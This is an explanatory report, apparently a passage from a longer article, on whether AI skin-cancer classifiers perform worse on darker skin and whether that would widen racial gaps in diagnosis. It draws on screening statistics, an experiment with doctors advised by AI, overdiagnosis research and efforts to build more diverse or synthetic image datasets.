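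The scale of the problem is hard to judge from Fitzpatrick 17k, because its diagnoses came from the atlases and were not confirmed by biopsy. When Groh and colleagues asked a dermatologist to check 504 of the images, the dermatologist judged 3.4 percent to be mislabeled and only 69 percent to be clear examples of the condition on the label. Groh and colleagues did not report the error rate separately for light and dark skin, and only a biopsy, not a second look at the same pictures, could detect a cancer that looks harmless in a photograph. A direct test would be to train one network twice on the same dark-skin images, once with labels from photographs and once with labels from biopsies.

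### One threshold for two populations

A single threshold can produce a gap in sensitivity between lighter and darker skin even when a classifier's AUROC is the same for both. In an invented example, a classifier scores ten lesions on lighter skin and ten on darker skin, with five cancers in each group. Each score on darker skin is 0.30 lower than its counterpart on lighter skin.

| Invented scores | Cancers | Harmless lesions |
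|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.65, 0.48, 0.42, 0.38, 0.34 |
| Darker skin | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 |

In each group, the cancer scores higher than the harmless lesion in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88 for both. The developer has tested the classifier only on lighter skin and chooses a threshold of 0.55.

| Threshold | Group | Cancers flagged | Harmless lesions cleared |
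|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Lighter skin | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 0.55 | Darker skin | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 0.25 | Lighter skin | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.25 | Darker skin | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

At a threshold of 0.55, the classifier misses four of the five cancers on darker skin. A threshold of 0.25 works as well for darker skin as 0.55 does for lighter skin, but it would flag every harmless lesion on lighter skin. No single threshold suits both groups, even though the classifier separates cancers from harmless lesions equally well in each.

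Pope and colleagues' network missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms on dark skin, both before and after the team balanced its training set. ModelDerm and DeepDerm showed the same pattern in the Stanford test. A shift in scores can't fully explain the results for those two classifiers, because their AUROCs also fell.

Scores may run lower on dark skin because of what the network learned from its training images. Among Pope and colleagues' test images for the unbalanced network, 27 percent of light-skin lesions were cancers, compared with 14 percent of dark-skin lesions. If the training images had a similar mix, a network that learned this difference would give lower scores to dark-skin lesions. This would be correct on average, and the scores could even be accurate estimates of the chance of cancer. But a single threshold would then miss a larger share of the cancers in darker-skinned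 patients, because the lower rate of cancer in their group lowers the score of every lesion, including the malignant ones. Preventing the network from using skin tone would avoid this, but it would also discard information that is correct for the group as a whole.

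## Would a less accurate tool widen racial gaps in diagnosis and survival?

Adamson and Smith warn that darker-skinned patients could fall further behind. Lower accuracy on darker skin makes this possible but not certain, because a tool's effect depends on the care patients would have had without it.

### What the tool replaces

In this invented example, 100 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin each have a melanoma. A program would catch 85 of the melanomas on lighter skin and 65 of those on darker skin. A specialist would catch 85 and 75, and a general practitioner 60 and 50. Real doctors also seem to do worse on darker skin. The table shows how many melanomas are caught before and after the program is introduced.

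| What the program replaces | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | 85 → 85 | 75 → 65 | 10 → 20 |
| A general practitioner | 60 → 85 | 50 → 65 | 10 → 20 |
| No care at all | 0 → 85 | 0 → 65 | 0 → 20 |
| A specialist visit, for people the program clears | 85 → 72 | 75 → 49 | 10 → 23 |

The bottom row describes false reassurance, where people who would all have seen a specialist now go only if the program flags their lesion. A melanoma is diagnosed only if both the program and the specialist catch it. The figures assume that the program's mistakes and the specialist's are unrelated.

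The gap widens in every row, but darker-skinned patients are worse off only when the program displaces a specialist or keeps people away from one. When it replaces a general practitioner, or when patients would otherwise get no care, it leads to more of their melanomas being found, even though lighter-skinned patients gain more. People who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether to use the program if some care most about equality and others about the number of cancers caught.

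A less accurate tool can narrow the gap if it goes to people who can't see a specialist. Suppose that 10 percent of lighter-skinned patients and 30 percent of darker-skinned patients can't see one, and that only they use the tool. Without the tool, specialists catch about 77 melanomas in the lighter-skinned group and 53 in the darker-skinned group, a gap of 24. With it, the totals are 85 and 72, a gap of 13.

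### How tools compare with existing care

Software now roughly matches dermatologists on average at diagnosing melanoma. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies that enrolled patients as they came to the clinic. The software caught 80.9 percent of melanomas and cleared 75.6 percent of other lesions, while dermatologists caught 78.6 percent and cleared 75.3 percent. However, the share of melanomas the software caught ranged from 16.4 to 100 percent across the studies, and nine of the 11 included only pigmented lesions or lesions that a doctor already suspected. The paper reports no results by skin tone, so a tool could match dermatologists overall and still do worse than them on dark skin. That happened in the Stanford test, where ModelDerm and DeepDerm caught fewer of the cancers on skin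 types V and VI than the dermatologists did.

Doctors are also less accurate on skin of color, so the tool's accuracy gap should be compared with theirs. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, found 16 studies that compared the accuracy of doctors or medical students on light skin and skin of color. Accuracy was lower on skin of color in 11 studies, higher in three and no different in two. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Half of the studies tested students, 13 relied on quizzes or written cases, and none took place where most patients have darker skin.

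Primary care doctors are easier to improve on. The *Final Recommendation Statement* (2023) from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, puts clinicians' sensitivity in detecting melanoma by looking at the skin at 40 to 70 percent and their specificity at 86 to 98 percent. Those ranges cover dermatologists as well as primary care doctors. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 review, describes a Swedish study by Papachristou and colleagues in which primary care doctors using a phone app caught every invasive melanoma. Results like this make it plausible that a tool could be less accurate on darker skin than on lighter skin and still outperform the local doctor on darker skin, but the study gives no direct evidence of that.

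A person with no access to care benefits from any cancer the tool finds, but only if someone can then biopsy and remove it. For an uninsured patient, a correct warning may lead only to a bill or a long wait.

False reassurance is the most worrying case because it can keep patients from reporting a melanoma. According to the USPSTF, most melanomas are found when patients notice a lesion and report it, or when a clinician happens to see it. The same 2026 review cites a test by Marri and colleagues of Aysa, a consumer app, in a semiurban part of India. The right condition was among the app's top three answers 86.1 percent of the time across 12 kinds of skin disease, but its sensitivity for malignant tumors was only 10 percent. Its overall accuracy would therefore have misled people about how well it detected cancer.

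### Doctors advised by an AI

In practice, a tool often advises a doctor instead of replacing one. Groh, Badri and colleagues tested this arrangement in a large experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024). They built a website that imitated teledermatology, in which doctors diagnose from photographs, and used 364 images of 46 skin diseases. Eight diseases, including eczema, Lyme disease and secondary syphilis, accounted for 78 percent of the images. About a third of the images showed skin types V and VI, which the team called dark, and the rest showed types I to IV, which it called light.

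The participants came from 39 countries and included 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. For each image, doctors typed up to three diagnoses without a list of options. They then saw an AI's suggestion and could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their diagnoses or ignore it. The main analysis used the first ten images completed by each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who finished at least ten.

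Before seeing the AI's suggestion, specialists listed the right disease for 38 percent of images and generalists for 19 percent. Participants overall were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. The gap was seven points among generalists who said that most or all of their patients were White.

Groh and colleagues randomly assigned each doctor to one of two AIs. One was a real neural network that was right on 47 percent of the images. The other was the same network with 65 percent of its wrong answers replaced by right ones to imitate a future system, and it was 84 percent accurate. Neither AI's accuracy differed meaningfully by skin tone. On the eight main diseases, the real network was right 56 percent of the time on light skin and 58 percent on dark.

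| Result | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease among three guesses, all images | 38% | 19% |
| Shortfall on dark skin, three guesses | 3 points (p = 0.117) | 4 points (p = 0.008) |
| Leading diagnosis right, eight main diseases, unaided | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with the real network | 36% | 22% |
| Right disease listed at all, eight main diseases, unaided | 37% | 17% |
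| Right disease listed at all, with the real network | 60% | 47% |
| Change in the skin-tone gap with the real network | No significant change | 5 points wider |

Both groups improved a great deal, and generalists using the artificially improved AI were four points more accurate than unaided specialists. But the gap in generalists' accuracy between light and dark skin widened, even though the network worked equally well on both. By a rough calculation from these figures, the real network raised the accuracy of generalists' leading diagnoses by about 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin.

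Groh and colleagues' tentative explanation is that the AI prompts doctors to consider other diseases, and generalists may know too little about dark skin to tell which ones they can rule out. In the survey before the test, 67 percent of the primary care doctors said they had not had enough training in diagnosing patients with skin of color, compared with 33 percent of the dermatologists. If the explanation is right, a tool with no performance gaps could still produce unequal results in clinics where doctors are unsure of themselves.

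The experiment did not include an AI that was worse on dark skin, but the doctors' responses to bad advice give some idea of what would happen. When the AI was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its mistake in fewer than 2 percent of answers. When all of their own guesses were wrong too, specialists adopted the AI's wrong suggestion as their leading diagnosis 10 percent of the time and generalists 14 percent. An assistant that made more mistakes on dark skin would probably do more harm by failing to help than by misleading doctors who were right. The layout of the website mattered about as much as the AI's help. Accuracy fell by 12 points for specialists and 7 for generalists when the button for accepting the AI's suggestion as the leading diagnosis moved from the top of the list to the bottom.

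Most of the images showed inflammatory disease, so the experiment provides limited evidence about skin cancer. The only cancer among the main diseases was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, with 48 images. It can resemble eczema, and its most common form, mycosis fungoides, was one of the rare cancers in the Stanford collection. Specialists' leading diagnosis for this cancer was right 10 percentage points less often on dark skin. Before any software was involved, both groups of doctors were also less likely to refer it for biopsy on dark skin, while specialists were more likely to order biopsies there for eczema and pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash.

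The doctors also saw only one photograph per case, could not question the patient, and earned only $5 or $10 for taking part. Accuracy would probably be higher for everyone in real consultations, but it is harder to guess whether the gaps would shrink too.

### What rarity does to the numbers

Because melanoma is rare in Black people, the same level of accuracy produces different results for them than for White people. Suppose a program screens one million White people and one million Black people with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. At the yearly rates in Adamson's slides, 37 and 1 melanomas per 100,000, 370 people in the White group and 10 in the Black group would have melanoma. The last column shows the results if sensitivity in the Black group fell to 50 percent.

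| Per million people screened | White group, 90% sensitivity | Black group, 90% sensitivity | Black group, 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with melanoma | 370 | 10 | 10 |
| Melanomas flagged | 333 | 9 | 5 |
| Melanomas missed | 37 | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 199,926 | 199,998 | 199,998 |
| People flagged for each melanoma found | about 600 | about 22,000 | about 40,000 |

The bottom row expresses the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have cancer, in another form. That share is about 1 in 600 for the White group and 1 in 22,000 for the Black group, even though the program is equally accurate on both. The two groups have nearly the same number of false alarms because almost everyone screened is healthy, but the program finds 37 times as many cancers in the White group.

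Relative and absolute measures give opposite impressions of the performance gap. If the program's sensitivity is 50 percent for Black people and 90 percent for White people, a Black person with melanoma is five times as likely as a White person with melanoma to be told that nothing is wrong. This ratio is the right measure of whether the program treats patients with the same disease equally. But the program misses only 5 melanomas per million Black people, 4 of them because of the gap, compared with 37 per million White people. These counts are the right ones for deciding where better software would catch the most cancers. Even so, the missed cases add up nationally. Culp and Lunsford counted 359 melanomas a year in Black Americans, and the program would miss about 180 of them at 50 percent sensitivity, compared with 36 at 90 percent.

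Closing the gap by lowering the threshold for Black patients would cause many more false alarms. If it raised sensitivity from 50 to 90 percent but reduced specificity from 80 to 70 percent, then for every million people the program would find 4 more melanomas and raise 100,000 more false alarms, or 25,000 for each extra melanoma.

The calculation involves several simplifications:

- It treats a year's diagnoses as the number of melanomas present on the day of screening. The true number could be higher or lower.
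- It gives each person a single result. A program that judged ten harmless moles separately, with 80 percent specificity for each, would flag at least one of them in 89 percent of people.
- It assumes the same specificity for both groups, but ModelDerm and DeepDerm raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. With 50 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, the program would flag about 20,000 Black people for each melanoma found, slightly fewer than in the original calculation.
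- It uses race in place of skin tone.
- It leaves out carcinomas. Including the rough rates from Adamson's slides would change the figures to about 1 cancer in 8 flags for the White group and 1 in 4,000 for the Black group.

These results also depend heavily on who is tested. Suppose that doctors refer 1,000 worrying lesions from each group, and that 50 in the White group and 10 in the Black group are cancers. If the program's sensitivity is 90 percent for White patients and 50 percent for Black patients, it would miss 5 cancers in each group. For Black patients, that is 5 missed per 1,000 lesions, compared with 5 per million people in mass screening, so a performance gap does far more damage in triage. It also harms patients whose doctors were already suspicious.

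### Whether screening saves lives

Finding a melanoma early helps a patient only if earlier treatment improves the outcome. In 2023, as in 2016, the USPSTF gave skin cancer screening by clinicians an "I" grade, meaning there was not enough evidence to weigh its benefits and harms for people without symptoms.

The best available data came from Germany, where a one-year screening program covered 360,288 people in one region. Five years later, melanoma deaths had fallen 49 percent there compared with surrounding areas, but by ten years the death rate had returned to about its original level. Germany had meanwhile begun screening nationwide, and its yearly death rate from melanoma rose from 2.7 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, a larger increase than in other European countries. A study of 1.4 million people in the national program found far fewer melanoma deaths among those screened. But that difference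 shrank after researchers adjusted for lead time, the extra years that patients appear to survive only because they learn of the disease sooner.

Survival depends heavily on stage at diagnosis, but the panel could not find consistent evidence that routine skin checks lead to earlier diagnosis.

If screening helps, it will help less in a group where melanoma is rarer. Melanoma kills roughly 3 or 4 Black Americans per million each year and about 27 White Americans per million. A program that halved those deaths would save about 2 lives a year per million Black people and 14 per million White people. It would also send the same large number of healthy people per million in each group for further tests.

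Adamson, a critic of screening, told National Geographic that doctors should not promote melanoma screening for people without symptoms, and he called for a large, long-term trial. In an editorial, *The USPSTF I Statement on Skin Cancer Screening* (2023), he called the panel's conclusion an opportunity, not a disappointment. Healio (2023) reported his warning that without better research dermatologists would end up "disappointed with a fifth I statement." De Vere Hunt, Lester and Linos (2023), in *Insufficient Evidence for Screening Reinforces Need for Primary Prevention of Skin Cancer*, argued that the weak evidence strengthens the case for prevention. But prevention mostly means sun protection, which probably does little against acral melanoma.

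Terrence Cronin Jr., then president of the American Academy of Dermatology (2023), stressed that the panel had not recommended against screening. Dr. Donahue, a panel member, told MDedge that the European programs did not represent the US population. The panel asked for studies that include the full range of skin colors, and for research on whether screening reduces deaths from acral melanoma. A quick look at the soles and nails might help Black patients more than a full-body check, but nobody has tested that.

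The panel's statement covers only people without symptoms, so it does not apply to someone who has noticed a changing mole. It is therefore a strong argument against using cameras to screen every pharmacy customer, but a weak one against triage software or diagnostic aids.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis, or finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, distorts survival figures and harms patients, who go through surgery, scarring, worry and years of follow-up without benefit.

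Adamson, Suarez and Welch (2022) tried to measure overdiagnosis in *Estimating Overdiagnosis of Melanoma Using Trends Among Black and White Patients*. Between 1975 and 2014, melanoma diagnoses rose about fourfold in White women and sixfold in White men, but by less than 25 percent in Black people. Melanoma deaths fell by about a quarter among Black people, which the researchers took as a measure of how much medical care had improved. They estimated how much deaths among White people would have risen without that improvement and used the result as the true growth in the disease, which was 60 percent for White women. If true cases grew 1.6-fold while diagnoses grew fourfold, about 40 percent of the diagnoses in 2014 were true cases. The researchers put overdiagnosis at 59 percent in White women and 60 percent in White men.

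The method relies on better care having helped Black and White patients equally. If it helped White patients more, melanoma must have increased faster among them than the researchers estimated, and there was less overdiagnosis. The range for men is also wide, from 32 to 75 percent. But Adamson, Naik and colleagues (2024) got similar results with a different method in *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA*. They estimated that 49.7 percent of melanomas diagnosed in White men in 2018, and 64.6 percent in White women, were overdiagnosed. Most of the overdiagnosed melanomas were in situ, meaning they had not grown below the skin's top layer. A 2026 review, *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, adds that patients with in situ melanoma are about as old as patients with invasive melanoma, or older. They should be younger if every in situ melanoma became invasive.

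Adamson told Healio (2022) that overdiagnosis is concentrated in White people because they are the most likely to have skin exams. He and Welch argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019 that AI would make the problem worse. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* summarizes their argument. Developers train a network on images that pathologists labeled as cancer or not cancer, but no firm standard separates the two in early lesions. The network learns to find whatever pathologists call cancer, including growths that would never have harmed anyone. Because software is fast and cheap, doctors will order more exams and find more such growths. In an opinion article for the Miami Herald, Adamson and Welch named mole-screening software as an example.

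Later evidence supports Adamson and Welch's point about disagreement among pathologists. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 lesions that doctors had suspected of being melanoma. All eight agreed on only 424, and disagreement was especially common for the thinnest melanomas. Adamson and Welch proposed training software on three categories instead of two: lesions that a varied panel of pathologists all call cancer, lesions they all call harmless, and lesions on which they disagree.

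Many dermatologists accept the risk of overdiagnosis. One wrote in Dermatology Times (2024) that doctors can't tell before removal which melanomas will spread, and that most colleagues would rather remove a harmless one than miss a dangerous one. That is reasonable for a single suspicious lesion, but it is a less convincing reason to examine millions of people who have noticed no suspicious lesions.

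Overdiagnosis can also make the racial gap in survival appear to widen when no patient's outcome has changed. Suppose that 7 of every 100 White patients with melanoma and 32 of every 100 Black patients die of it within five years. Survival is then 93 and 68 percent, close to the real figures. If a new tool that works best on light skin finds 50 more harmless melanomas for every 100 White patients, 7 of 150 White patients die. White survival rises to about 95 percent and the gap grows from 25 points to 27, although the same number of people die. Death rates and the number of advanced melanomas per 100,000 people are therefore better first measures than survival percentages of whether software has widened the outcome gap.

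### Access, tumor site and other skin diseases

Some causes of late diagnosis in Black patients, such as lack of insurance and tumors on the soles of the feet, have little to do with how well anyone reads an image. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would miss a melanoma on a sole that nobody photographed. By the rough calculation from Culp and Lunsford's data, earlier diagnosis might close only around half of the survival gap, and image-reading software could at best provide part of that improvement. On this view, Adamson and Smith identified a real flaw in the tools but exaggerated how much it would affect patients.

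Poor access may bring more patients into contact with the software, which weakens that objection. Tjiu and Lu suggest that AI could expand triage in places with few dermatologists, although they don't think current tools are good enough to work without a clinician. Patients in these places are the least likely to get a second opinion after a wrong answer. If Black patients are more likely to depend on the software alone, its accuracy on dark skin will matter more to them than to patients who can easily see a specialist.

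Another objection is that cancer may be the wrong disease to worry about. Groh and colleagues report that 2.69 percent of people in a large American research program had atopic dermatitis, the most common kind of eczema. That is 26,900 per million people, compared with 10 new melanomas a year per million Black people. In their experiment, specialists' leading diagnosis for cases of atopic dermatitis was correct 18 percentage points less often on dark skin. If all of those 26,900 people had dark skin and each sent one photograph to a dermatologist, that gap would mean about 4,800 more wrong diagnoses per million people. In the screening example, lower sensitivity led to 4 more missed melanomas.

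A missed melanoma can kill, while a wrong first guess about eczema usually causes delay and discomfort. But some of the other conditions that doctors recognize less well on dark skin are also dangerous. Ding and colleagues list cellulitis, Lyme disease and meningococcemia, a blood infection that can kill within hours. For most darker-skinned patients, a tool's accuracy on rashes and infections will matter more often than its accuracy on cancer. That is a reason to test both, though the cancer gap can still do harm.

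The argument that the risk is overstated is strongest for mass screening, where a performance gap adds very few missed melanomas and false alarms do more harm. It is weak for triage and for phone apps that people use to check a lesion they have already noticed. Cancer is more common in those settings, and a false "harmless" result can prevent an appointment that would otherwise have taken place.

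### Stage and survival after deployment

No published study appears to have measured stage at diagnosis or survival after doctors or patients started using image-reading software for skin cancer, in any racial group. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the last step of the 2018 warning.

The promised benefits are just as untested. *AI Dermatology's Unfulfilled Promise* (Zeuner and Brinker, 2026) points out that nearly every paper on AI for melanoma cites early detection as a motive, but that the studies measure accuracy and seldom separate early tumors from late ones. Algorithms that had won the ISIC competitions did substantially worse on a collection rich in thin and in situ melanomas. Zeuner and Brinker call for studies that track deaths from melanoma, unnecessary procedures and the burden of follow-up. The evidence on whether AI reduces biopsies is mixed, according to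 Sollis and colleagues. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the effects of these tools on patients' outcomes as uncertain across primary care.

The closest evidence comes from dermatologists who review photographs remotely. *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma*, a 2025 review, covers seven studies that reported tumor severity, usually as Breslow thickness, the depth in millimeters to which a melanoma has grown. In a Spanish study, melanomas averaged 1.06 mm in patients referred with photographs and 1.64 mm in those referred the usual way. In a Swedish study, the median was 1.0 mm with photographs and 2.2 mm with paper referrals. Faster access to an expert may well have led to earlier diagnosis. But none of the studies assigned patients at random, and dermatologists rather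 than software read the photographs.

*Impact of Dermatologic Screening and Methods on Breslow Thickness in Melanoma* (2026) compared patients who had had a skin check in the two years before their diagnosis with patients diagnosed at their first visit to a dermatologist. Melanomas averaged about 0.7 mm thick in the patients with earlier checks and 1.8 mm in the others. Checking more often made no further difference.

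A drop in average tumor thickness doesn't prove that a tool helps patients, because overdiagnosis also lowers the average. If a clinic that finds ten melanomas averaging 1.8 mm starts to find ten harmless ones of 0.2 mm as well, its average falls to 1.0 mm even though it catches no dangerous tumor earlier. Comparing death rates avoids this problem, but melanoma is so rare in Black people that the study would have to be enormous. By a rough calculation, showing that a tool had halved their melanoma deaths would take about 25 million person-years of follow-up, or 2.5 million people followed for ten years. The same study in White people would need about an eighth as much follow-up.

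## Can more varied images, synthetic images or changed training close the gap?

Developers can try to make their tools more accurate on dark skin before survival data are available. In his slides for the Food and Drug Administration, Adamson listed three ways: oversample lesions on darker skin, design a separate algorithm for darker skin (which he called "less ideal"), or digitally alter images to imitate dark skin. Researchers have tried versions of all three, and some have changed how a network learns without adding any images. Most report smaller gaps, but nearly all measured the improvement on very few real cancers on dark skin, sometimes fewer than ten. Adding real images of dark skin has the best evidence, but it is also the slowest remedy.

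### Collections built to include darker skin

A grant from L'Oréal and the Melanoma Research Alliance, a nonprofit, paid for the Stanford team's Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) and helped pay for a second collection, MIDAS. In *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues enrolled patients who came to clinics at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic between August 2020 and April 2023 with a lesion that worried a dermatologist, rather than searching old records as was done for DDI. They planned to photograph each lesion with a phone from 15 and 30 centimeters and to take a dermoscopic image.

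This method gives a realistic picture of a clinic, including how few dark-skinned patients it sees. Only about 134 of the 796 patients (16.8 percent) had skin types III to VI. The pathologists found 46 invasive melanomas and 47 in situ melanomas across all skin types.

ModelDerm, one of the classifiers from the DDI study, did better on darker skin in MIDAS, with 78 percent accuracy on types III to VI and 59 percent on types I and II. Chiou and colleagues suggest that its training images, many of them South Korean, helped. The mix of lesions may explain as much of the difference. ModelDerm correctly identified 79 percent of harmless lesions but only 47 percent of cancers, so its accuracy tends to be higher in a group with a smaller share of cancers. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are cancers, the difference was small, at 0.57 against 0.53.

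In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) showed advertisements to American adults who searched Google on a phone for any of 3,000 phrases, such as "mole with irregular border." About 14 percent of the people who saw an advertisement clicked on it, and 6 percent of those who clicked sent in photographs. Google's project, called SCIN, collected 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions in eight months. Dermatologists named each condition from the photographs and whatever the contributors had written about themselves.

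Nearly a third of the SCIN contributors who gave their race or ethnicity were not White, but Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans made up a smaller share of them than of the US population. The collection is also of little use for skin cancer, because growths of any kind, including harmless ones, made up less than 5 percent of it and the labels were not based on biopsies.

For *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania, where most patients have dark skin, photographed 1,653 patients with ordinary phones. Most were children with eczema, fungal infections or scabies. A network trained on these photographs chose among four groups of conditions about as accurately on type VI skin (73 percent balanced accuracy) as on type III (72 percent), and did worst on type IV (66 percent). This is further evidence that conditions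 on dark skin are not inherently hard for a network to classify, although the task involved rashes rather than skin cancer.

| Collection | Images | Skin types | Cancers confirmed by biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | 656 | All; 207 images of types V–VI | 171, of which 48 on types V–VI |
| MIDAS | 3,830 | 16.8% of patients had types III–VI | 93 melanomas and about 210 basal cell carcinomas, plus other cancers |
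| SCIN | 10,408 | All; under 1.5% of people in the three darkest of ten tones | None |
| PASSION | 4,901 | III–VI | None |

The collections with the most dark skin have almost no cancer, and the one with the most biopsy-proven melanomas has little dark skin. Other recent collections have the same problem or are described in too little detail to tell. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists DermaCon-IN, 5,450 clinical images from India with expert ratings of skin tone, but it covers skin conditions in general. *DermAI* (2025) describes a phone app that has gathered 3,401 images in two years. It classes 608 of them as malignant, but all the images come from only 200 lesions, so there must be far fewer separate cancers.

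Only six of the 5,240 lesions in MILK10k, the collection Frederickson and colleagues used to test GPT-5.2, were on skin with the darkest tone rating, although Practical Dermatology's *Multimodal "Toolkit" Enhances AI Detection of Skin Lesions* (2025) described diverse skin tones as prominent in the collection.

Chiu and colleagues added a contrast score to DDI's existing photographs, but the dataset has gained no new patients. In 2024 they called it the only collection with both biopsy results and a full range of skin types. By one count, Fitzpatrick 17k has 206 images of cancers on dark skin (types V and VI), more than four times as many as DDI. But nobody confirmed those diagnoses by biopsy, and Gottfrois and colleagues note that other researchers found many duplicates, irrelevant pictures and wrong labels in the dataset.

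### Why cancers on dark skin are slow to collect

The Stanford team searched ten years of records and found only 48 cancers on type V and VI skin. At that rate, a single hospital would need about 50 years to collect the 250 or so needed to detect a ten-point difference in sensitivity, and more than 150 years if only common cancers counted. Fifty similar hospitals could collect about 250 in a year. Albert Chiou, who worked on both DDI and MIDAS, told the Melanoma Research Alliance that a long-term solution would probably not come from a single institution.

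Besides rarity, Chiou and colleagues point to unequal access to academic medical centers, where researchers build most image collections. The barriers that delay diagnosis therefore also keep patients out of the data. Gottfrois and colleagues report that many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people. Confirming a cancer also requires someone to remove tissue and a pathologist to examine it.

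Pooling images from many hospitals creates another problem, because a network may learn features specific to each hospital along with those of the disease. Gottfrois and colleagues' network had a balanced accuracy of 61 percent when trained on patients from two of their three collection areas, and 68 percent when trained on the same number of images from all three. If most dark-skin cancers in a pooled collection come from one hospital, the network may treat that hospital's camera or lighting as a sign of cancer.

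### Consent, privacy and payment

A person who gives a photograph to a public collection can't easily take it back, because someone may have already downloaded a copy. The MIDAS researchers got written consent, and the public version contains only images from Stanford patients who agreed to their release, according to Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS*. Ward and colleagues warned SCIN contributors that someone might identify them, and advised them not to post the same pictures on social media. Trained staff blacked out faces, tattoos and landmarks. The researchers also removed the hidden data that phones attach to photographs, searched the web for matching copies and wrote a license that forbids users to identify anyone.

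These protections make small groups harder to study. If fewer than ten SCIN contributors shared a combination of identifying details, the researchers changed those details to "unknown" or merged the people into a larger group. This is sensible, but it is most likely to remove details about the people whom earlier collections left out. Blacking out faces can also hide the lesion, and Ward and colleagues deleted pictures in which no skin condition remained visible.

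Whether to pay contributors is less settled. Ward and colleagues describe theirs as volunteers. A company can build a commercial product from public images, and the people pictured will usually receive nothing. Paying them might bring in more patients and would recognize their contribution. It might also push poor patients to give up privacy they would otherwise keep, and the shortage of images is worst for groups with less money. A hospital could instead offer patients a direct benefit, such as a free skin examination, though that would favor people who live nearby.

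### Oversampling and separate programs

Oversampling can mean collecting a larger share of dark-skin images than dark-skinned patients make up, as Stanford did for DDI, or training a network on the same few images many times. Repetition is easy, but it adds no new tumors. If a developer repeats each of 48 cancer images 20 times, the network trains on 960 images that show only 48 cancers, and it may memorize them. Rotating and cropping the images makes memorizing harder, but it can't add a type of tumor that the collection lacks.

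The evidence is stronger for collecting real images than for generating synthetic ones. In the Stanford experiment, fine-tuning on a few hundred DDI images closed the gap, though only on pictures from the same clinics. Pope and colleagues' test of balanced training was too small to show whether balancing helped.

*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) shows how few suitable images there are. It combined DDI with Fitzpatrick 17k and excluded diagnoses that did not suit a clear comparison of benign and malignant lesions. That left 2,110 images, of which only 216, about 10 percent, showed skin types V and VI.

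A separate program for darker skin would have to learn from those 216 images without the other 1,894, many of which would help it recognise cancer on any skin. Aggarwal's two small networks, one for lighter and one for darker skin, both did little better than guessing. Someone would also have to decide which program to use for a patient with type IV skin, and a developer would have to test and maintain two products. These problems support Adamson's view that separate programs are the less attractive choice, but they matter less in a country where most patients have similar skin. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that other researchers built specifically for Thailand, partly from artificial images of dark skin.

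### How developers make artificial images

The simplest methods change the colors of a real photograph. Paxton and colleagues describe one that turns each picture into 180 color variants, and another that shifts the lightness and yellowness of the skin by the typical difference between two Fitzpatrick types. A method called CIRCLe makes a copy of each picture in another skin type, then penalizes the network during training if its internal description of the copy differs from that of the original. This pushes the network to treat the two as the same lesion.

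Generative models produce new pictures. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and training them against each other improves both. For diffusion models, which are newer, developers add random speckle to real photographs in small steps until nothing recognizable remains, then train a network to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn pure speckle into a new picture. A written instruction such as "melanoma on dark brown skin" can steer the result. The developer adds the picture to the training set and uses the instruction as its label, so the diagnosis does not come from a real patient or a biopsy.

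*DermDiff*, a diffusion model meant to reduce racial bias in diagnosis, was trained on Fitzpatrick 17k and ISIC images, with DDI kept as a test set. This is a fair type of test because DDI contains real, biopsied lesions from outside the training data, but it relies on the same 48 dark-skin cancers as most other studies.

Training a generator also requires images of dark skin, and some images classified that way may show lighter skin. Shabu and colleagues, who wanted to add artificial dark-skin images to the ISIC collection, first estimated skin type from the color of each picture. They counted 8 melanomas on type V skin and 215 on type VI. Melanoma is very unlikely to be 27 times as common on the darkest skin as on the next darkest. Shadows or parts of large, dark tumors probably account for many of the 215. A generator trained on these pictures would learn to imitate mismeasured photographs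 as if they were examples of dark skin.

### Realistic pictures of the wrong disease

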